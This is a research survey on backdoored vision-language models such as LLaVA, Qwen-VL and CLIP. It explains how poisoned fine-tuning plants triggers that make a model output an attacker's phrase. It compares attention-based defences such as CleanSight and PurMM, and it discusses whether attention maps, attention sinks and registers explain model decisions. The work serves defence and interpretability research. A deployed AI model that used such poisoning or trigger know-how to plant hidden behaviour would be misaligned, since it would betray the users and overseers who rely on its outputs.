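Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied backdoors of this second kind in *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models*, which presents their defence, CleanSight. They fine-tuned the adapter of LLaVA-1.5-7B on 3,000 examples, half of them poisoned. In four of the six attacks they tested, the trigger made the model reply "You have been hacked lol" instead of answering. In the other two, TrojVLM and VLOOD, it made the model insert that phrase into an otherwise normal answer.

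In the middle layers of such models, visual tokens usually get much less attention than text. Triggered images reversed this pattern. Attention to the image rose sharply, attention to the question fell, and the visual tokens with the highest weights lay in the trigger region. Zhang and colleagues call this attention stealing, and measure it in each head by

S = (attention to the visual tokens) / (attention to the question tokens)

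If a head gives 20 percent of its attention to the image and 40 percent to the question, S is 0.5. If a trigger changes these shares to 50 and 20 percent, S rises to 2.5. The ratio leaves out the system text, and it doesn't depend on how the attention is spread within the image.

CleanSight computes S for every head in layers 10 to 12 of LLaVA-1.5-7B. Zhang and colleagues chose these layers based on earlier experiments that blocked attention between image and text one layer at a time and measured how much the answers worsened. The image began to influence the text noticeably around layer 10, and its influence was strongest in layers 12 to 14.

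The detector standardizes each ratio using its mean and standard deviation on 200 clean examples, then combines the results into one distance. It flags an input whose distance exceeds that of 99 percent of the clean examples. The detector distinguished clean from triggered inputs more reliably when it kept the heads separate than when it averaged them.

When CleanSight flags an input, it finds the visual tokens that received attention weight above a set threshold from any head in layer 12. In all later layers, it lowers these tokens' attention scores so that their weights are almost zero. It does not change the image.

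### Changing the pixels and changing the attention

The table compares this intervention with three methods that alter the image. The figures are attack success rates in percent on VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs, and COCO, a captioning dataset. The warp attack is WaNet. ZIP blurs the image and then restores its detail with an image generator.

| Defence | Patch, VQAv2 | Blend, VQAv2 | Warp, VQAv2 | Patch, COCO | Blend, COCO | Warp, COCO |
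|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.22 | 99.61 | 98.83 |
| Blurring | 100 | 100 | 99.22 | 84.77 | 97.27 | 99.22 |
| Flipping, shrinking and rotating | 82.81 | 97.66 | 92.58 | 31.25 | 87.50 | 59.38 |
| ZIP | 80.47 | 84.77 | 7.03 | 34.25 | 65.23 | 5.86 |
| CleanSight | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.39 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that these backdoors are largely insensitive to pixel changes. That fairly describes the VQAv2 results, except for ZIP on the warp, but on COCO, geometric changes alone stopped about two thirds of the patch attacks. The trigger can reach the language model only through the pixels, so where an attack survived, the changes must have left enough of the trigger intact.

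Part of the effect may come from a general tendency to give the attacker's target response. In at least one test, Zhang and colleagues found that the poisoned model often gave this response to clean images that had been flipped, shrunk and rotated. Half of the fine-tuning examples trained the model to give it, so the model may do the same for many odd-looking images. *ProjLens* (2026), a study of backdoors in the adapter, found a similar tendency. In one poisoned LLaVA, the probability score for the attacker's refusal on clean images rose from 13.3 to 50.9 percent, although the model still answered normally.

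In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues changed only the attention, blending the weights that output tokens give to visual tokens with increasing proportions of a uniform distribution. Attack success dropped quickly, and the backdoor no longer worked when the weights were completely uniform, even though the trigger was still in the picture.

Suppose the image gets 60 percent of a head's attention, and four trigger tokens account for 40 of those 60 points. Flattening spreads the 60 percent evenly over 576 image tokens, so the four trigger tokens together get about 0.4 percent. If the image's total stays at 60 percent, the question gets no more attention in that layer than it did before. The attack's failure after flattening would then mean that the concentration on the trigger mattered more than the loss of attention to the text, so "stealing" would be a slightly misleading name for the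 cause.

### How strong is this as evidence of cause?

Flattening attention tests whether the trigger depends on the attention it draws, which an attention map can't show. It gives the trigger tokens an ordinary weight while keeping their content available, at least until the changed attention alters later layers. The test is imprecise because flattening also removes the model's ability to focus on any object. For stand-alone encoders, the most similar tests use written words rather than backdoors.

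CleanSight's pruning is more selective, but setting a token's weight to zero also blocks its content. The result therefore shows that the attack depends on the pruned tokens after layer 12, but not that it depends on their weight being unusually high.

It is also unclear how selective the pruning was. The default threshold is an attention weight of 0.0001, and a single head that spread only 6 percent of its attention evenly over the image would be enough to put every visual token above it. The main results may therefore come from removing much of the picture. In a separate test, though, a threshold ten times higher, which would prune fewer tokens, also brought attack success close to zero.

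As a control, Zhang and colleagues removed 90 percent of the visual tokens at random, and the patch attack still succeeded every time. If the patch touched nine tokens, random removal would have deleted all nine in about 39 percent of images (0.9⁹). Tokens outside the patch must therefore also have contained information about the trigger, which is possible because the encoder mixes information between image patches before the language model receives the tokens. Pruning by attention presumably worked because it removed those tokens too.

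The timing fits a causal role for attention. Zhang and colleagues used the logit lens, which converts the model's internal state after each layer into next-word probabilities. On clean images, the correct answer, "Yes", became more probable from layer 11 onwards. On triggered images, the shift in attention was detectable in layers 10 to 12, but "You", the first word of the attacker's sentence, did not overtake "Yes" until layers 24 to 32. With CleanSight, the probabilities for triggered images followed almost the same course as for clean ones.

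### How widely does the result hold?

CleanSight reduced attack success rates from at least 92 percent to at most 4.74 percent across six attacks and four datasets. TrojVLM was generally the hardest attack to stop. Zhang and colleagues suspect that it shifts attention only mildly because its outputs keep most of the original meaning. If so, the photograph still contributes a good deal to the answer when the backdoor works, so TrojVLM doesn't fit the strict definition of hijacking.

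They also describe performance on clean inputs as almost unchanged, which is true in most cases. But with the VLOOD attack, the score on OKVQA, a set of questions that require outside knowledge, fell from 66.54 to 53.26.

CleanSight also worked on LLaVA-1.5-13B, InstructBLIP and Qwen2-VL, where it reduced the success rate of all three attacks to zero. The supplement to *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* adds tests on four sizes of Qwen3-VL, from 2 to 32 billion parameters. The attack success rate fell from 100 percent to zero in all 12 combinations of model and attack, and the clean score never dropped by more than 2.6 points. When the researchers trained backdoors to keep attention looking normal, CleanSight still held the attack success rate to 7.4 percent or less.

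*ProjLens* starts its explanation from the visual tokens rather than from attention. It found that poisoning the adapter pushed these tokens in nearly the same direction for every image, towards the attacker's output, and that this push grew with the length of the input vectors. Removing a small component of the weight change largely repaired the model, and restoring it raised attack success from 0 to 89.1 percent.

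The two accounts are compatible. When only the adapter is trained, the language model's query and key maps stay the same, so the trigger can draw more attention only if the adapter changes the visual tokens, which affects both their keys and their values. The studies' results differ for small patches, possibly because of patch size. In *ProjLens*, a small patch meant to cause refusals worked on only 1.5 percent of images, while Zhang and colleagues' patch reached 98.8 percent at the same poisoning rate of 10 percent.

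### Removing the trigger tokens before the language model

In *PurMM*, Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) use the term "attention hijacking" for the same kind of model. They found that attention maps for clean and triggered images looked alike in shallow layers but diverged in deeper ones, where attention concentrated on the trigger. They argue that this is why a poisoned model still works normally on clean images.

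Their defence averages the attention that each visual token receives from itself and all later tokens. In every layer, it groups the tokens by this average and marks the group with the highest values. It keeps a token marked only if that token, or one next to it, was marked in the deeper half of the layers. It then sets the embeddings of the tokens still marked to zero and runs the model again.

The trigger was a black square in the centre of the image, one sixteenth of the image's width. The table gives the success rates, in percent, before and after the defence. The last two columns give accuracy for ScienceQA and IconQA, and agreement with human captions for Flickr30k.

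| Test | Success on LLaVA-1.5 | Success on InternVL2.5 | LLaVA's score on triggered images, before / after | LLaVA's score on clean images, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 99.55 / 0.84 | 97.47 / 8.53 | 0.35 / 83.94 | 84.63 |
| IconQA | 84.40 / 4.04 | 93.07 / 31.52 | 11.11 / 72.56 | 80.07 |
| Flickr30k | 83.00 / 5.40 | 85.50 / 27.30 | 11.23 / 65.37 | 66.22 |

The recovered scores are the most useful result because they measure how often the right answer returned. Once the suspect tokens were removed, LLaVA did almost as well on triggered images as on clean ones on ScienceQA and Flickr30k. The information about the picture had still been available during the attack, but a small group of tokens had kept it from determining the answer. InternVL2.5 recovered less completely, and nearly a third of the attacks on IconQA still succeeded.

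Zeroing a token's embedding removes its content as well as its ability to draw attention, so it is closer to covering the trigger than to changing the attention weights. The maps served only to locate the trigger. Both the example maps and the benchmark scores are evidence that deeper layers locate it better. Without the deep-layer filter, the recovered score fell from 83.94 to 75.81 on ScienceQA and from 65.37 to 47.53 on Flickr30k, presumably because the shallow layers had also marked useful parts of the picture.

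Ge, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *EntropyScan* that poisoned models differed most from clean ones in the language model's first layer, even on images without a trigger. This could still be compatible with the claim about shallow layers, because they compared two models on the same image, whereas Jiang and colleagues compared two images in the same model. Fine-tuning could change the first layer's attention equally for all images, while the trigger makes no visible difference until later layers.

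### Does attention always collapse onto the trigger?

In *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2025) had earlier used the concentration of attention to find poisoned training examples. For each layer of the language model, they averaged the first answer token's attention to the image across heads and computed the entropy of the result. With 576 visual tokens, the maximum entropy is ln 576, or 6.36. If all the attention fell on four trigger tokens, the entropy could be at most ln 4, or 1.39.

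The method uses only layers in which the entropies of the training examples form two well-separated groups. It averages each example's entropy over these layers, deletes the low-entropy group and fine-tunes the original model again on the rest. On ScienceQA with LLaVA-1.5, it found 94.69 percent of the poisoned examples, and 98.82 percent of the examples it deleted were poisoned. After retraining, the attack succeeded 0.05 percent of the time, compared with 97.32 percent when the model was trained on all the examples. This shows that concentrated attention was a reliable sign of the trigger in that model, but deleting the examples would have prevented the backdoor whether or not attention was the cause.

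The pattern doesn't hold for every trigger or model. *TCAP* (Liu, Fang and Cong, 2026) tested the entropy method on ScienceQA with newer models. The table gives F1 scores on a scale from 0 to 100, which combine the share of poisoned examples found with the share of deletions that were correct.

| Model | Entropy, patch | Entropy, blend | TCAP, patch | TCAP, blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5 | 97.87 | 0 | 100 | 98.34 |
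| LLaVA-NeXT | 6.71 | 2.82 | 99.92 | 98.85 |
| Qwen3-VL | 25.05 | 15.88 | 96.43 | 95.04 |

A blended trigger is present in every visual token, so the model doesn't need to focus on a few of them, and the entropy sometimes even rose. The poor results for patches on LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen3-VL are more surprising. On Qwen3-VL, the entropy method caught nearly all the poisoned examples, but only by flagging about two thirds of the training set.

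TCAP measures how each head divides its attention between the system text, the image and the user's question. Liu, Fang and Cong found that triggers changed this division in only a few heads, mostly in deep layers. Some of these heads moved attention from the system text to the image, while others did the opposite. Averaging over all heads in a layer, instead of selecting the responsive ones, lowered the F1 score for blended triggers to between 15 and 43.

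This helps explain how CleanSight could succeed on Qwen3-VL where entropy failed, since CleanSight too measures each head's total attention to the image. Attention stealing doesn't describe every head, however, because some give the image less attention when the trigger is present. TCAP also detected a trigger that was only the word "Hello!" before the question, so a shift in attention between parts of the input isn't specific to visual triggers.

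### What carries over to a stand-alone encoder?

In both CLIP's encoder and LLaVA's language model, a trigger that gains attention weight must take it from something else. PurMM's recovered answers also resemble the results of Zhang and colleagues' prompt defence for CLIP, which restored most of the correct labels with the trigger still visible. In both cases, the trigger overrode information about the photograph without destroying it.

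But CLIP's image encoder receives no text, so CleanSight's ratio has no equivalent there. In LLaVA, a trigger could draw all its extra attention from the question without reducing the attention on the rest of the photograph. In CLIP, the same gain would have to come from the rest of the photograph or from the class token's attention to itself.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the same kind of image changes stopped the backdoor much more effectively in a poisoned CLIP than in LLaVA. They link this to training, since poisoning had shaped CLIP's whole encoder, while LLaVA's encoder was frozen. The share of poisoned examples and the form of the output may also matter. BadCLIP's training data was 0.3 percent poisoned, compared with 50 percent in the main LLaVA experiments, and making LLaVA produce a fixed sentence may be easier than making CLIP match an image to one particular caption. Covering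 or distorting the image can therefore give different results for the two kinds of model, even if both backdoors depend on captured attention.

BadVision is the closest link between them, because its backdoor is in the encoder. CleanSight assumes an untampered encoder, and pruning might not help much against BadVision. If most of the visual tokens already depict the target scene, those left after pruning would too. Researchers would have to flatten the attention inside the encoder to find out whether captured attention produced those tokens.

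## When is an attention map a good guide to what the model relied on?

It is hard to check whether a heat map of an ordinary photograph is right, because a model that recognises a dog may have used the ears, the fur or the lawn. An experimenter who adds a patch trigger knows which pixels changed the label, because the rest of the image stayed the same. Some researchers have therefore planted backdoors to evaluate explanation methods.

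### Grading heat maps with planted triggers

In *What Do You See?*, Lin, Lee and Celik (2020) tested seven explanation methods on 36 poisoned convolutional networks. In half of them, a grey square 20, 40 or 60 pixels wide produced a single target label. In the other half, triggers that differed in colour, shape or texture produced eight different labels. The researchers applied the methods to 100 ImageNet photographs with triggers and drew a box around the area each heat map highlighted.

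Their overlap score is the area shared by the box and the trigger, divided by the total area the two cover, so a perfect box scores 1. The recovery rate is the percentage of images that the model labels correctly again after the researchers replace the pixels inside the box with those of the original photograph. Restoring the original pixels avoids the side effects of covering the area with a black square. The table averages the published figures over the 18 models in each half.

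| Method | Based on | Overlap, one label | Recovery, one label | Overlap, eight labels | Recovery, eight labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | gradients | 0.46 | 74 | 0.42 | 78 |
| Guided backpropagation | gradients | 0.49 | 73 | 0.48 | 63 |
| Grad-CAM | gradients | 0.31 | 60 | 0.29 | 68 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | gradients | 0.51 | 74 | 0.53 | 66 |
| Occlusion | changing the image | 0.37 | 58 | 0.51 | 87 |
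| Feature ablation | changing the image | 0.40 | 71 | 0.44 | 82 |
| LIME | changing the image | 0.43 | 82 | 0.34 | 97 |

Lin and colleagues conclude that only LIME, which fits a simple model to the outputs for many altered copies of the image, can uncover the whole trigger. LIME restored the most labels, but its average overlap with the eight-label triggers was only 0.34. Few trigger pixels remained after the replacement, so LIME's boxes must often have been much larger than the trigger, which means that an imprecise map can still get a high recovery rate.

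Results also depended on the network. With single-label triggers, Grad-CAM's boxes restored 88 percent of the labels on ResNet50 but less than 40 percent on VGG16. Occlusion found a 60-pixel trigger on VGG16 fairly well in the corner (an overlap of 0.54) but hardly at all in random positions (0.10). Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to the fixed steps in which the covering window moves. They also found that a partly removed trigger could still cause the wrong label. Covering one piece of a large trigger may therefore leave the output unchanged, in which case the occlusion map will be dark in an area that determined the output.

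Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, object that this design doesn't guarantee that the trigger alone changed the prediction. They also consider comparing areas too crude. Their own benchmark restores the highest-scoring pixels one by one instead of a whole box, and measures how much of the trigger's effect remains. For the attacker's label, the remaining effect is

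(s(restored) − s(clean)) / (s(triggered) − s(clean))

where s is the model's score for that label. If the score is 2 on the clean image, 12 on the triggered image and 4 after restoration, a fifth of the effect remains. A similar formula measures how far the score of the correct label has recovered.

Yang and colleagues tested nine methods on poisoned ResNet-18 models. Methods that score individual pixels generally did better than Grad-CAM and similar methods, which start from a coarse grid. All nine were better at lowering the score of the attacker's label than at restoring the correct one. The rankings also changed with details that papers often leave out, such as whether the map uses absolute values. More visible triggers weren't easier to find. The benchmark left out occlusion and LIME because they take a lot of computation and are reportedly unreliable, so it provides no evidence for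 or against LIME's good result.

Neither benchmark includes a vision transformer or an attention map. In the closest test, by Subramanya and colleagues, covering the area highlighted by gradient-weighted rollout stopped most attacks on ViT-Base. No one seems to have used triggers to rank raw attention, rollout and newer methods on CLIP.

Triggers are also an unusually easy test, because one small area decides the label almost alone. If a method misses a trigger, it is hard to trust on other images. Even if it finds triggers, it could still be wrong about an ordinary photograph, where the evidence may be spread over the whole object and its surroundings.

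### Is attention an explanation?

The main dispute about attention maps began with text models. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) compared attention weights with gradients and with how much the output changed when they left out one word at a time. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), they found no consistent correlation between attention weights and either measure.

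Jain and Wallace then kept the trained models but changed their attention weights, first by shuffling them and then by searching for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but left the prediction almost the same. They often found such weights. They argue that if a model gives the same answer when it attends to other words, a map of the original weights can hardly explain that answer.

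Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) reply in *Attention is not not Explanation* that this search produced separate weights for each example, and no single trained model had to be able to produce them all. They instead trained complete models to make similar predictions with different attention. They also gave the original models' attention weights to a much simpler network that processed each word separately. The original weights helped this network more than the alternative ones did, so they contained information about which words mattered. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that a second explanation doesn't make the first one wrong, and that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on what someone expects of one.

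The task matters too. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the same kind of training did not produce clearly different attention for question answering or for judging whether one sentence follows from another. These tasks may leave less room for attention to vary, or the training method may just have failed.

A single attention head in a ViT can produce the same output with different attention weights. In ViT-Base with 16-pixel patches, the head's output for the class token is a weighted sum of 197 value vectors with 64 numbers each. Keeping the sum unchanged imposes 64 conditions on the 197 weights, and the requirement that they add up to 1 is one more. The weights can therefore change slightly in at least 132 independent directions without affecting the head's output.

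The banana model has only 50 tokens, fewer than the number of conditions, so usually no other weights give exactly the same output. In the finer-grained model, such alternative weights certainly exist, but Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection still applies, because a ViT computes its weights from queries and keys and may be unable to produce most of these alternatives.

### A patch with 90 percent of the attention can contribute less

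A simpler problem is that attention weights leave out the size of the value vectors. Suppose a head attends to only two patches, a piece of wall and a dog's ear, and both value vectors point towards the label "dog". Each patch's contribution to the score is then its attention weight times the length of its value vector.

| Patch | Attention weight | Length of value vector | Contribution to "dog" |
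|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Ear | 0.1 | 10 | 1.00 |

The attention map is bright on the wall, but the ear supplies 69 percent of the score. With these weights, the wall contributes less than the ear whenever its value vector is less than one-ninth as long as the ear's.

The wall still affects the score, mainly by taking attention away from the ear. If we set the wall's value vector to zero but leave its attention weight alone, the score falls only from 1.45 to 1.00. If we delete the wall's token, softmax gives all the attention to the ear, and the score jumps to 10. A patch's direct contribution to the output can therefore be very different from the effect of removing it.

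### Attention sinks

Real models have patches like the wall. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) examined attention sinks, the bright spots that many ViTs show on plain background. In the largest DINOv2 model, most patch tokens had a final norm (vector length) between 0 and 100. The 2.37 percent of tokens with norms above 150 were classed as outliers, and they appeared mostly in patches that closely resembled their neighbours.

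Darcet and colleagues tested what the outliers contained by training linear models to predict different kinds of information from individual tokens. The figures are percentages of correct answers, except for the reconstruction error.

| Information read from one token | Ordinary patch | Outlier patch | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in the image | 41.7 | 22.8 | not tested |
| Error in reconstructing the patch's pixels | 18.38 | 25.23 | not tested |
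| ImageNet category | 65.8 | 69.0 | 86.0 |
| Type of aircraft | 17.1 | 79.1 | 87.3 |
| Type of car | 10.8 | 85.2 | 91.5 |

The outlier tokens had lost much of the information about their own patch and gained information about the whole image. Darcet and colleagues think that large models learn to recognise redundant patches and reuse their tokens for storage. If that is right, a bright spot on the wall may mean that the class token is collecting a summary of the aircraft. Information about a trigger could also reach the class token through a background token, and the last layer's map would then highlight the background patch instead of the trigger. No study cited here has tested whether this happens with a backdoor.

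In the 40-layer DINOv2 model, the outliers emerged around layer 15 and only after a third of the training. Among six sizes of DINOv2, only the three largest had them, but OpenCLIP and the classifier DeiT-III had them even at base size. The original DINO had none. How common they seem also depends on the definition. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) counts the top 2 percent of norms in each model as outliers. This gives every model the same share of outliers, so the share can't show which models have the problem.

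High-norm tokens get high attention scores because of their direction, according to *Bifocal* (2026). The model normalises all tokens to the same length before computing attention, so a large norm doesn't raise the score directly. But high-norm tokens still point in a similar direction after normalisation, and the class token's query gives keys from that direction a high score, whatever the patch shows. *Bifocal* corrects its attention maps by subtracting the part that the norm predicts.

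### Do sinks contribute anything?

Darcet and colleagues found the bright spots in OpenCLIP maps made from queries and keys, but not in maps made from values. The value projection seems to filter out the outliers, which would make them much like the wall in the example.

Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) show in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* that this is only one of two possibilities. In the largest DINOv2 model, many sinks in the early and middle layers had value vectors less than a fifth as long as normal. A head that attends to such a sink adds almost nothing to the other tokens. This is useful when the head has nothing to add, because softmax forces it to attend somewhere. In deeper layers, other sinks had value vectors of normal length and sent nearly the same information to every token, but they look the same as the first kind in an attention map.

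A sink whose value vector is a fifth as long as the other patch's does not always produce the effect in the two-patch example. With attention weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the sink would still contribute almost twice as much as the other patch (0.18 against 0.10).

Fesser and colleagues also changed the sinks and measured the effect on the final patch tokens. For sinks with short value vectors, setting those vectors to zero changed the tokens little, but removing the attention on the sinks disrupted them. This matches the example, in which deleting the wall mattered much more than emptying it. For the deeper sinks, removing their contribution did change the tokens.

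In models that combine images and text, some of the attention on image sinks seems interchangeable with attention on text. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) reports that, in models with full attention, removing an image sink shifted its attention to a text sink rather than to the relevant object. The attention map changed, but the answers stayed nearly the same. Jain and Wallace described a similar result, but here the alternative weights came from the model itself.

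### Moving the sinks out of the picture

Darcet and colleagues removed the outliers from the patches by training models with a few extra tokens, called registers, that correspond to no part of the image and that the model discards at the end. The registers took over the outliers' role. Adding four registers increased computation by less than 2 percent.

Registers hardly affected DINOv2's ImageNet classification accuracy, which went from 84.3 to 84.8 percent. They had a much larger effect on an algorithm that finds objects without labels by comparing patches. With DINOv2, the share of images in which it correctly located an object rose from 35.3 to 55.4 percent on one set of photographs. With OpenCLIP, the share fell slightly, from 38.8 to 37.1 percent, probably because the algorithm used OpenCLIP's value vectors, which were already free of bright spots.

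In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) achieved much the same without retraining. In OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16, the outliers appeared after the MLP in layer 6, and fewer than ten of that MLP's neurons were consistently very active on them. The researchers copied each of these neurons' highest activation to a chosen token and set the neuron to zero on all other tokens. This moved the outliers to any patch they chose, or to an extra token outside the image, and the class token's attention moved too. Doing the same with randomly chosen neurons had no such effect.

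The sinks distort the attention map, but they also serve a function in the model. When Jiang and colleagues switched these neurons off without providing another place for the outliers, ImageNet accuracy fell from 71.3 to 55.6 percent. Adding a constant extra key and value to each head restored it to 71.3 percent.

Their most telling experiment used photographs containing misleading words. When they moved the outliers in OpenAI's CLIP onto the patches that contained the text, the share of photographs labelled with the written word fell from 50.5 to 7.5 percent. Painting over the text instead had nearly the same effect (7.6 percent). If attention moved with the outliers, as it did in OpenCLIP, the text patches drew more attention than before but had much less influence on the label. Similarly, high attention on a trigger's patch in a late layer wouldn't prove that the pixels there influenced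 the label.

### A clean map can still be wrong

After the sinks moved into an extra token, OpenCLIP's attention maps matched the outlines of objects better by two of three measures. The average overlap with the correct outline rose from 34.7 to 40.0 percent, while the share of correctly assigned pixels fell from 76.0 to 74.2 percent. But a map that fits the object better doesn't necessarily show more accurately what the model relied on.

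Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, tested this on four sizes of DINOv2 with registers. In the last layer, they let the class token collect information only from the patches, or only from the registers, and compared the results with its normal output. In the small and base models, the patches alone gave almost the same representation, so the attention map was a fair summary of that layer. In the large and giant models, they did not. A classifier trained on the normal output also did poorly when given only the information from the patches.

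For one photograph, the giant model's map highlighted the objects, but the information collected from those patches was almost unrelated to the layer's total output (cosine similarity −0.0092). This was because most of the information came from the registers, which the map leaves out. Lappe and Giese note that not every image showed such a strong mismatch.

The giant model had a similar problem even without registers. The class token had almost reached its final state before the last layer, and the residual connection carried that state forward, so the last layer's attention made only a small correction. Someone who uses that layer's map to explain the label would be explaining only that correction.

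### Could sinks explain why heads overlap on clean images?

Huang and colleagues found that, on unpoisoned images, attention heads already overlap heavily in at least one layer. This may be partly because many heads send attention to the same sink, but no study cited here has tested that.

A shared sink could produce high overlap between heads without taking an extreme share of their attention. If each head in the banana model spread its attention over the 49 patches in its own random pattern, with a standard deviation equal to the average weight, the overlap would be about 0.5 without a sink. If every head instead gave about 27 percent of its patch attention to one shared sink, the overlap would rise to 0.88, the highest layer average on clean images in that model.

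In an example from *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025), a few tokens in CLIP's ViT-L/14 received a large share of the attention from all the other tokens in layers 11 to 13. The example averages attention over the heads, so it doesn't show how many heads contributed.

Other evidence counts against sinks as the explanation for the overlap. In a large DINOv2 model, Fesser and colleagues found that some heads had a sink for nearly 80 percent of images, while neighbouring heads never did. If six of a layer's 12 heads share a sink, only 15 of the 66 pairs of heads have it in common. Sinks are also less likely to explain the overlap in DeiT-T, a very small model, because the small versions of DINOv2 had no outliers.

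Researchers could use Jiang and colleagues' method to move the outliers into an extra token, leave that token out of the calculation, and measure the overlap again on the same clean images. A clear drop would show that sinks caused part of the overlap.

### Splitting CLIP's output by head and patch

Including the value vectors removes one of the main weaknesses of attention maps. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, use the fact that the residual connections turn CLIP's embedding into a sum. Apart from a normalisation step, each patch's contribution through one head is

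c = α P W z

where z is the token at that position, W combines the head's value and output maps, α is the class token's attention weight on the token, and P is the projection into the space that CLIP shares with text. Taking the dot product of c with the text embedding for "banana" shows how much that patch and head pushed the image towards the label. The contribution can also be negative, which an attention weight can't.

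Most of the direct contribution came from the last four attention layers. In ViT-L/14, replacing the direct contributions of all the MLPs with their averages lowered ImageNet accuracy only from 75.25 to 74.12 percent. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) later extended the approach to other kinds of vision transformer.

Gandelsman and colleagues compared their maps with others on 4,276 ImageNet photographs with hand-drawn outlines. The figures in the table are percentages, and the gradient-weighted method is an earlier one by Chefer and colleagues.

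| Method | Pixels assigned correctly | Average overlap with the outline |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 60.63 | 40.64 |
| Raw attention | 65.67 | 43.83 |
| Grad-CAM | 70.27 | 44.50 |
| Gradient-weighted | 69.21 | 47.47 |
| Decomposition by patch | 75.21 | 54.50 |

Rollout did worse than raw attention in this test, although it had been much better in one of Abnar and Zuidema's tests on text. But the test scores maps against the object's outline, which doesn't show what the model used. If CLIP recognised a waterbird by the lake behind it, an accurate map would highlight the lake and get a low score.

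On Waterbirds, a dataset that pastes birds onto land or water backgrounds, ViT-L/14 reached 47.7 percent accuracy on its worst combination of bird and background. Gandelsman and colleagues raised this to 72.9 percent by replacing the direct contributions of the heads that encode location with their averages. Doing the same to ten randomly chosen heads reached at most 57.7 percent in five tries. This supports the decomposition better than the outlines do, because the researchers used the decomposition to predict which heads to change, and the output then changed as expected.

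The decomposition covers only direct contributions, so if a trigger's information reached the class token through a background token, the map would highlight the background. The map would also miss much of the effect of triggers that cover the whole image, which He and colleagues traced mainly to the MLPs. MLPs may matter for these triggers even if they contribute little on ordinary photographs.

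### Which claim does each method support?

Applying the methods to the wall and the ear shows how much their results can differ. The figures come from treating the example as a one-layer model whose output is the score for "dog".

| Method | Wall | Ear | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.90 | 0.10 | where this head attends |
| Rollout | 0.45 | 0.05 | how much attention leads back to each patch |
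| Gradient-weighted | 0.45 | 1.00 | weight times the score's sensitivity to that weight |
| Decomposition | 0.45 | 1.00 | direct contribution to the score |
| Deleting the token | +8.55 | −0.95 | change in the score without the patch |

Raw attention weights are the right evidence for the claim that a trigger captures attention, provided they come from every head and layer. Attention rollout supports a weaker claim about the paths information could have taken. Like raw attention, it gives the wall nine times as much weight as the ear.

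Gradient-weighted maps and the decomposition agree here only because the example has a single layer with no processing after it. In a real model, only the gradient includes effects through later layers. Both methods can support the claim that a trigger favoured "banana" specifically.

Deletion is the most relevant test of whether a trigger determined the output, and it ranks the wall first. A patch may matter for its content or, like the wall, for the attention it takes from something else, and deletion doesn't show which. In a real photograph, painting over the wall might change very little, because the model could turn another plain patch into a sink.
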